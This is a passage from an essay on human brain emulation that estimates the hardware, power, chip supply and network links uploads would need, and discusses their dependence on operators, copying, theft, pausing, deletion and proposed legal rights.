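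Most other robots in data centres monitor the site and don't repair equipment. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists patrols and environmental sensing among their main jobs, and Fortune (2026) describes four-legged robots guarding sites. An inspection robot could find a coolant leak, but a person or another machine would have to fix it.

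Changing the hardware may be easier than building a robot as dexterous as a technician. Robotics and Automation News reports that in September 2025 SoftBank announced a server rack without cables, so that robots can slide servers in and out. If an upload's machine used racks like that, a fairly crude robot could deal with most dead chips by replacing the whole server. Leaking pipes, failed pumps and worn-out generators would need more varied repairs. The robots would also break down, so a machine that nobody visits would need robots that can repair one another.

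### Computers in orbit

A computer in orbit must run unattended and gets its power from the sun. AI computers in orbit have been small so far. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched one H100 chip and used it to train a small AI model. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a satellite with four of its own AI chips. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool. Google has confirmed contact with the satellite and says it is operating as expected, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*.

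Before the launch, Google exposed its chips to a radiation dose equal to five years in space. The radiation changed some stored bits, and restarting the chips could usually correct these errors. For an upload, restarting would mean going back to its last saved state.

Companies plan to put much more computing hardware in orbit. SpaceX has filed for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reports that the company plans to launch one with a 72-chip Vera Rubin system in late 2027. The startup Cowboy Space has announced a rocket that would carry five Vera Rubin racks, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*. The upload needs 97 such racks, which would take 20 flights to launch.

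Heat would be a serious problem at that size. A perfect radiator at 60 degrees Celsius gives off about 700 watts per square metre of surface, so getting rid of 25 megawatts would take a panel of about 18,000 square metres, or two and a half football pitches, radiating from both sides. The panel would need to be larger still to make up for the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth.

Moving the machine to orbit would remove the need for fuel, but its parts would have to be more reliable. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Mediasat's *Google sends prototype satellite for space data centers into orbit* (2026), thinks that tasks such as swapping a faulty chip are 10 or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex in orbit. Google's satellite will also fall back and burn up within about six years unless something pushes it higher, so an upload in a similar orbit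 would need propellant or a new satellite.

### Fuel, the grid and chip factories

Even a building with perfect repair robots would rely on people elsewhere for its electricity. Gas and coal power stations need fuel deliveries and operators, and power lines need repair after storms. If people stopped doing this work, many grids would probably fail within hours or days, and the building's backup diesel would add only a day or two.

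A solar farm would need no fuel. Panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a steady 25 megawatts would take about 100 megawatts of panels, covering roughly two square kilometres. The farm would also need enough batteries to last the night and several cloudy days. The panels might last for decades, but the batteries and the electronics that convert the current would need replacing after perhaps 10 to 15 years. The private supply would also have to cope with sudden changes in demand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports swings of tens of megawatts when thousands of GPUs pause or restart together, as an upload's chips would after every fault.

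Robots are beginning to help build solar farms. Machines from Built Robotics, for example, are working on solar power for Meta's Hyperion data centre (Ticong, 2026, *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*). They do one heavy, repetitive job on open ground, whereas maintaining the farm for 20 years would involve many small, irregular jobs, such as tracing a bad connection or rebuilding a battery unit after a fire.

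Chips are the hardest part of the supply chain to automate. A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more and depends on extremely pure chemicals, specialised machines from a few suppliers, and thousands of skilled staff. Memory chips usually come from a different company. To make their own replacement chips, a group of uploads would have to automate all of this, as well as the mines, refineries and transport behind it and the production of the robots that do the work. Today's robots are a long way from being able to do this, as they still need supervision to plug in a cable.

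The group would need very few chips, though. If 3.2% to 9% of 20,000 chips fail each year, it would need 640 to 1,800 replacements. A silicon wafer yields about 60 chips the size of an H100, so a year's supply would take about 10 to 30 wafers. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so building one to maintain a single upload would make little sense.

A stockpile of spare chips would be far cheaper than a chip factory. Twenty years of replacements would take about 13,000 to 36,000 chips, assuming they keep well in storage. At $40,000 each, they would cost between $500 million and $1.4 billion, compared with about $350 million to run the upload for a year. With a solar farm and robots that could swap servers and maintain pumps and batteries, one upload might live for decades without a chip factory. A population of uploads that wanted to multiply, as Hanson's do, would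 still need a factory.

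## What an upload could do from a fixed machine

For the last decades of his life, the physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move and needed nurses day and night. He still published research, supervised students and told his nurses what he wanted, using a computer that he eventually controlled with a cheek muscle. His life is a counterexample to the two doubtful inferences in the case for dependence, that someone who cannot move cannot act and that someone who needs people must obey the particular people caring for them. But Hawking had legal rights, an income, a choice of nurses and memories that nobody could edit, and an upload might have none of these protections.

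### What a network connection allows

With an ordinary internet connection, an upload running at human speed could do almost anything a person can do from a desk. It could write books, teach, give interviews or run a company. Ordinary wages wouldn't cover its running cost of $40,000 an hour, but that would limit only how long it could operate.

An upload's fame might earn more money than its work. If it were a copy of a celebrity, 3.5 million admirers each giving $100 a year would cover the whole $350 million. By Chomanski's measure of vulnerability, it would also be safer with millions of small donors than with one rich patron, because no single donor could stop the machine by ending their donations.

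An upload with money could hire people to do what it couldn't do itself, such as appear in court or inspect the building that houses it. Unless the law recognised the upload as a person, someone else would have to hold the money and sign the contracts. A company or a trust could do that, but the upload would then depend on directors or trustees as well as on its operators.

A slow upload could do much less. At a thirtieth of human speed, roughly what ordinary server memory might allow, it would take half an hour to give a one-minute answer and ten days to do eight hours' work. It could write letters and instruct staff, but it couldn't hold a telephone conversation.

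### A robot a thousand kilometres away

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. Controlling a robot at that distance would therefore add about 5% to the upload's reaction time, or perhaps 10% with the delays from indirect cable routes and network switches.

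Human brains already cope with delays in their own nerves, since an impulse from the foot takes roughly 20 to 30 milliseconds to arrive. A robot would have wires instead of nerves, so if it were close enough, signals from its foot could reach the upload sooner than signals from the person's own foot had reached the brain. If the robot were on the other side of the world, connected by 20,000 kilometres of fibre, the round trip would take as long as a human reaction, and the upload would be noticeably clumsy.

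The upload's speed matters more than its distance from the robot. At a thirtieth of human speed, the upload would take 6 seconds to react, but a robot that lost its balance would hit the floor in about one second, so the robot would need its own balance controller. It would probably need one anyway, because a brain emulation leaves out the spinal cord, which handles a person's fastest reflexes. The robot would also have to stop safely whenever a fault forced the upload to restart.

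Learning to use the robot could be harder than communicating with it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute about how closely an emulation's body must match the original. People learn their skills with a particular body, so those skills might be useless in a different one. But the brain's sensory and motor areas are laid out as maps of the body, which gives engineers a plausible way to connect a new one. If the upload can adapt, the body may only need to provide useful feedback.

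Many brain models don't meet that condition. The 2025 operation count leaves out long-term plasticity, without which an upload could never properly learn to use arms of a different length. An upload that could learn might need months of practice, at $40,000 an hour.

### When the operators cut or filter the connection

The operators' control over the connection determines how much of this the upload can actually do.

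| Connection | What the upload can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Video, sound and robot control | Everything described above | Nothing |
| Text only | Write, give instructions, talk by typing | Robots, calls |
| Text that a person reads before sending | Write letters and reports | Live conversation, urgent decisions |
| Incoming signals only | Follow the news | Any effect on the world outside |
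| None | Think, and live in a simulation | All contact |

An upload whose only senses were a distant robot's cameras and microphones would be blind and deaf if the link were cut. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Anders Sandberg, notes that an emulated brain wouldn't function properly without a body and an environment. Responsible operators would therefore keep simulated surroundings ready on the same machine, which takes little extra computation.

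One person could read everything written by an upload running at human speed, since even a prolific writer produces only a few thousand words a day, which take an hour or so to read. An upload running a thousand times faster could write millions of words a day, more than a small team could read.

The more the operators filter the connection, the less useful the upload would be to them, and they would be paying $40,000 an hour to run it. A very narrow connection could be enough for a laboratory that wanted only to study memory, but not for a family that wanted a relative back. Even with filtering, the upload can influence what anyone listening to it does.

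The operators would also control what information reached the upload. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who say that the manager of a simulated world might have "godlike powers" over a mind inside it. The manager could adjust the mind's psychology, cause apparent miracles, or change the past by restoring a saved state. An upload whose only connection to the outside world ran through its operators would have trouble checking whether the news it read was true, or whether a visitor was really its sister.

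### Moving by copying

An upload could leave the building as data. Sending a 2-petabyte upload over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 44 hours. A model that keeps every synapse occupies 3.5 petabytes and would take 78 hours to send. Over a one-gigabit home connection, even the smaller version would take six months.

If the upload kept running during the 44-hour transfer, much of the data would be out of date before the transfer finished, because a typical synapse receives about one impulse a second. The operators could pause the upload, or they could leave it running, record every signal that reached it from outside, and send the recording as well. If the program gives exactly repeatable results, the new machine could replay those signals at twice human speed and catch up with the original after another 44 hours.

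Sending an upload's data to another machine creates a second upload with the same memories and leaves the original on the old machine with the same operators. "Moving" an upload means that somebody then stops or deletes the original. An upload that sent a copy of itself away from a cruel owner would rescue the copy but would itself remain with that owner.

A saved upload is much more portable than a running one. A two-petabyte upload would fit on 67 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, weighing about 50 kilograms in total. A courier could fly them to another continent overnight, although each drive would take more than a day to fill and more than a day to read back.

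To run again, the upload needs another machine of the same class as the one it left. Scattered smaller computers wouldn't work, because impulses between neighbouring neurons take about a millisecond to arrive, and light travels only 200 kilometres through fibre in that time.

A brain's two halves might tolerate more distance. About 200 million nerve fibres join them, and signals typically take about 10 milliseconds to cross. If each fibre carried one impulse per second, at four bytes per impulse, the traffic would be 6.4 gigabits a second, which a 100-gigabit link could easily carry. Two machines of 10,000 H100s each, 1,000 kilometres apart, might therefore be able to run one upload between them. Nobody has tried this. Splitting an upload this way would make suitable hardware easier to find, but either of the two operators could then stop the upload.

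### How many machines could take an upload

The number of possible hosts depends on the world's stock of AI chips, which is growing fast. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The estimate draws on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Cuofano's newsletter *The State of AI Compute* (2026), a weaker source, gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025.

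Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it has kept growing at that rate, it reached between 34 and 49 million by October 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, made independently of those figures, gives a similar result. It projected 100 million by the end of 2027, with growth of 2.25 times a year, which implies 44 million at the end of 2026.

The table assumes 40 million H100-equivalents.

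| What the upload needs | H100s for each upload | Uploads on all the world's AI chips | Uploads on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient program, 10^15 FLOP/s | 16 | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| Event-driven, weakest synapses deleted | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Event-driven, every synapse kept | 50,000 | 800 | 8 |
| Event-driven, with 200 substances stored for each synapse | 1.8 million | 22 | None |

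Using every AI chip in the world for uploads isn't realistic, so the last column is the better guide. Even its figures may be too high for models whose chip count depends on memory. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that this ignores differences in memory. Google's sixth-generation chip is nearly as fast as an H100 by that measure but has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, so an upload would need about two and a half times as many of them as H100s. Newer Nvidia chips have more memory for their speed, so the conversion underestimates how many uploads they could run.

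To move to another machine, an upload would need the machine's owner to agree to host it, and there are far fewer owners than machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If all five refused, the upload would be limited to the remaining 29%, much of it in clusters that are too small. OpenAI and Anthropic are also expanding faster than the industry overall, which may leave less capacity for anyone else to rent.

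This scarcity makes the first uploads easier to control and harder to protect. The scarcity would disappear if somebody found the efficient program, because thousands of organisations own 16 H100s or could rent them.

### A patient, a company and a ruler

Under Chomanski's definition, an upload is vulnerable to any supplier that it can't replace and that is free to refuse. To make the upload obey, the supplier also needs a believable threat, so it must be better off withholding what it supplies than tolerating disobedience. Many people and organisations depend completely on others without obeying them, because at least one of these conditions isn't met.

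The comparison with a patient on a ventilator fails for an upload that has no legal rights, because the law protects the patient from having to obey the staff. It also fails because stopping a ventilator kills the patient, while stopping an upload's machine can be a pause. A pause is an easier threat to carry out because it is reversible. Operators who would never kill anyone might be willing to pause an upload for a week, and could tell themselves that it hadn't felt anything.

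A company can't work without electricity either, but it doesn't have to take orders from its power supplier, because it has a contract, it may be able to switch suppliers, and the supplier would lose income by cutting it off. An upload that paid its own running costs would be in a similar position. If the operator paid them, it would save $40,000 for every hour the upload was off, and it could earn money by renting the chips to someone else. The operator could also rewrite the upload's mind, which a power company can't do to its customers.

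Rulers depend on other people more than anyone else does, since a king needs others to grow his food, guard his door and fight his wars. They obey him largely because each expects the others to obey, and to punish anyone who doesn't. An upload could hold power in the same way. If a company's founder died and an upload of her took over, the engineers running her machine might follow her instructions as the rest of the staff did.

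The comparison with a ruler fails because an upload in power might be easier to remove. Overthrowing a king usually takes a conspiracy, while one engineer with the right access might be able to stop an upload. The operators could make that harder by requiring several people to agree to a shutdown. Removing an upload permanently might be harder than removing a human ruler, because loyal staff could restart it from a saved copy.

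Chomanski considers air passengers, who depend on the crew for their lives. He thinks this dependence is unobjectionable partly because they choose to board. The flight also ends after a few hours. An upload may never have agreed to its situation, and it can't leave.

A trust set up for the upload could own the machine and employ the people who maintained it. The upload would need those people just as much, but they would be its staff and couldn't lawfully tell it what to do. They could still resign, and if they all did so at once, the machine would eventually stop. Repair robots would further reduce the staff's power over the upload.

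### Secure computers, and who controls them

The discussion so far assumes that whoever owns a machine controls it. Eckersley and Sandberg examine what happens if that isn't true. They ask whether brain emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophically dangerous, and whether policy could make it safer. Much of their answer, including their warning about stolen computing time, depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

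Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is broadly safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The hardware estimates support this. Uploads on 2026 chips would run at about human speed, and 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 20 of them. By the middle of the century, the same scan might run in a shipping container, and the world might have enough hardware for millions of uploads. But the main obstacle is brain data, so achieving emulation sooner would take much faster progress in neuroscience.

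They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start. Presumably a larger and more varied first population would make it harder for one person's copies, or one owner, to dominate, though the effect would be small with room for only 20 emulations.

They think publishing the technology should make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They point to some arguments that security is achievable, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

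Who owned the software would also affect how dependent an upload was. An upload consists of a person's brain data and the program that runs it. If one company owned the program, the upload could run only where that company allowed, even if many other machines were suitable. With an open-source program, any willing owner of enough chips could host it.

Eckersley and Sandberg's warning about theft becomes more serious as the hardware an upload needs shrinks. A thief running a stolen upload on stolen computing time would need about 20,000 connected chips for as long as it ran, and the chips' owner would lose $40,000 an hour. If an upload needed only two servers, the owner would lose about $32 an hour and might not notice.

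The upload's safety also depends on who controls access to the machine. If only the operators have access, the upload is protected from thieves but is completely under the operators' control. If the upload held the keys instead, the operators couldn't read or alter its mind, though they could still cut the power. If nobody could secure the machine, strangers could erase or copy the upload. Erasing it needn't damage the hardware, so an attacker could reuse the chips, and an upload might be an easier target for murder than a person.

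### Pausing, copying and deletion

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) discusses how to treat emulated animals and people. For emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain, Sandberg proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the real animal. In the talk that Gizmodo reported, he suggested assuming that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the brain it copies. On that assumption, an upload can suffer and have plans that its operators might frustrate.

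Pausing an upload raises the question of how long a pause is acceptable. Sandberg asked in the talk when people should "pull the plug" on an emulation, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead. He also suggested that emulations might have a right to run in real time, so that they could take part in ordinary society. An owner short of money might run an upload for only one hour a day, which would cut the annual cost from $350 million to about $15 million. The upload would feel no interruption, but its children would age 24 years for every year it experienced.

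Copying is harder for an upload to detect than pausing. An upload can tell that it has been off if it notices the date has jumped, but Sandberg warns that it may not notice being copied. A thief could store a stolen copy for 20 years, until the hardware to run it was cheap, and the copy would then wake up under a stranger's control. Improving the original machine's security after the theft wouldn't help that copy.

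Deletion is hardest to judge when several copies exist. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's article, lists among the open questions what happens if people "kill" one version and leave others running. If two copies separated a minute ago, deleting one destroys a minute of memories, which some people would consider a minor loss. If they separated ten years ago, they might have different friends, jobs and opinions, and deleting either one would look much more like killing a person. A law would have to set a cutoff between these cases, though there is no obvious place to put it.

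An upload's legal position could be very weak at first. A Gizmodo article considers the possibility that a successful human emulation would count as a non-person, with no protection against destructive editing. It proposes rights for humanlike emulations, including rights not to be shut down or altered against their will, to see their own source code, to keep their mental states private, and to copy themselves or refuse to be copied.

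Some of those rights would cost little to grant, such as the right to refuse copying. A right not to be shut down would oblige somebody to spend $350 million a year on one person. A right to unlimited copying would cost even more, because each copy would need another 20,000 chips and might claim the same right. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) caution in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that human norms are not always appropriate for digital minds without changes, and reproduction is an obvious example.

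A right to storage would be a more affordable minimum. Storing 2 petabytes at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month costs $40,000 a month, the same as running the upload for one hour. An owner who could no longer afford to run an upload could reasonably be required to save it, and to hand over the data if someone else offered to run it.

### Who would speak for a paused upload

Chomanski doubts that a single authority could protect uploads reliably. Officials could require a licence to create uploads, as some philosophers have proposed for parenting, but he thinks interest groups would take over the licensing body if licences brought money or prestige. He also looks at how well existing institutions protect vulnerable people. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence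 that research ethics boards achieve their aims. Voters could hold the authorities to account, but he suspects that most wouldn't know or care enough about uploads to do so.

The competition he prefers works only if uploads can leave. To leave, the first uploads would need 44 hours to transfer their data, the consent of whoever controlled the network link, and access to another of the very few machines that could run them. A right to leave would therefore have to include a right to have one's data sent elsewhere and some guarantee about the copy left behind.

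Even that wouldn't help an upload that was switched off and couldn't ask to leave. Chomanski discusses a similar problem with emulated cats and dogs, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, to give them a reason to look for abuse. He admits that these people would then profit from abuse, and that other institutions, such as liability insurers, might have to limit the temptation. The same arrangement could cover paused uploads, as long as somebody outside the building knew they existed.
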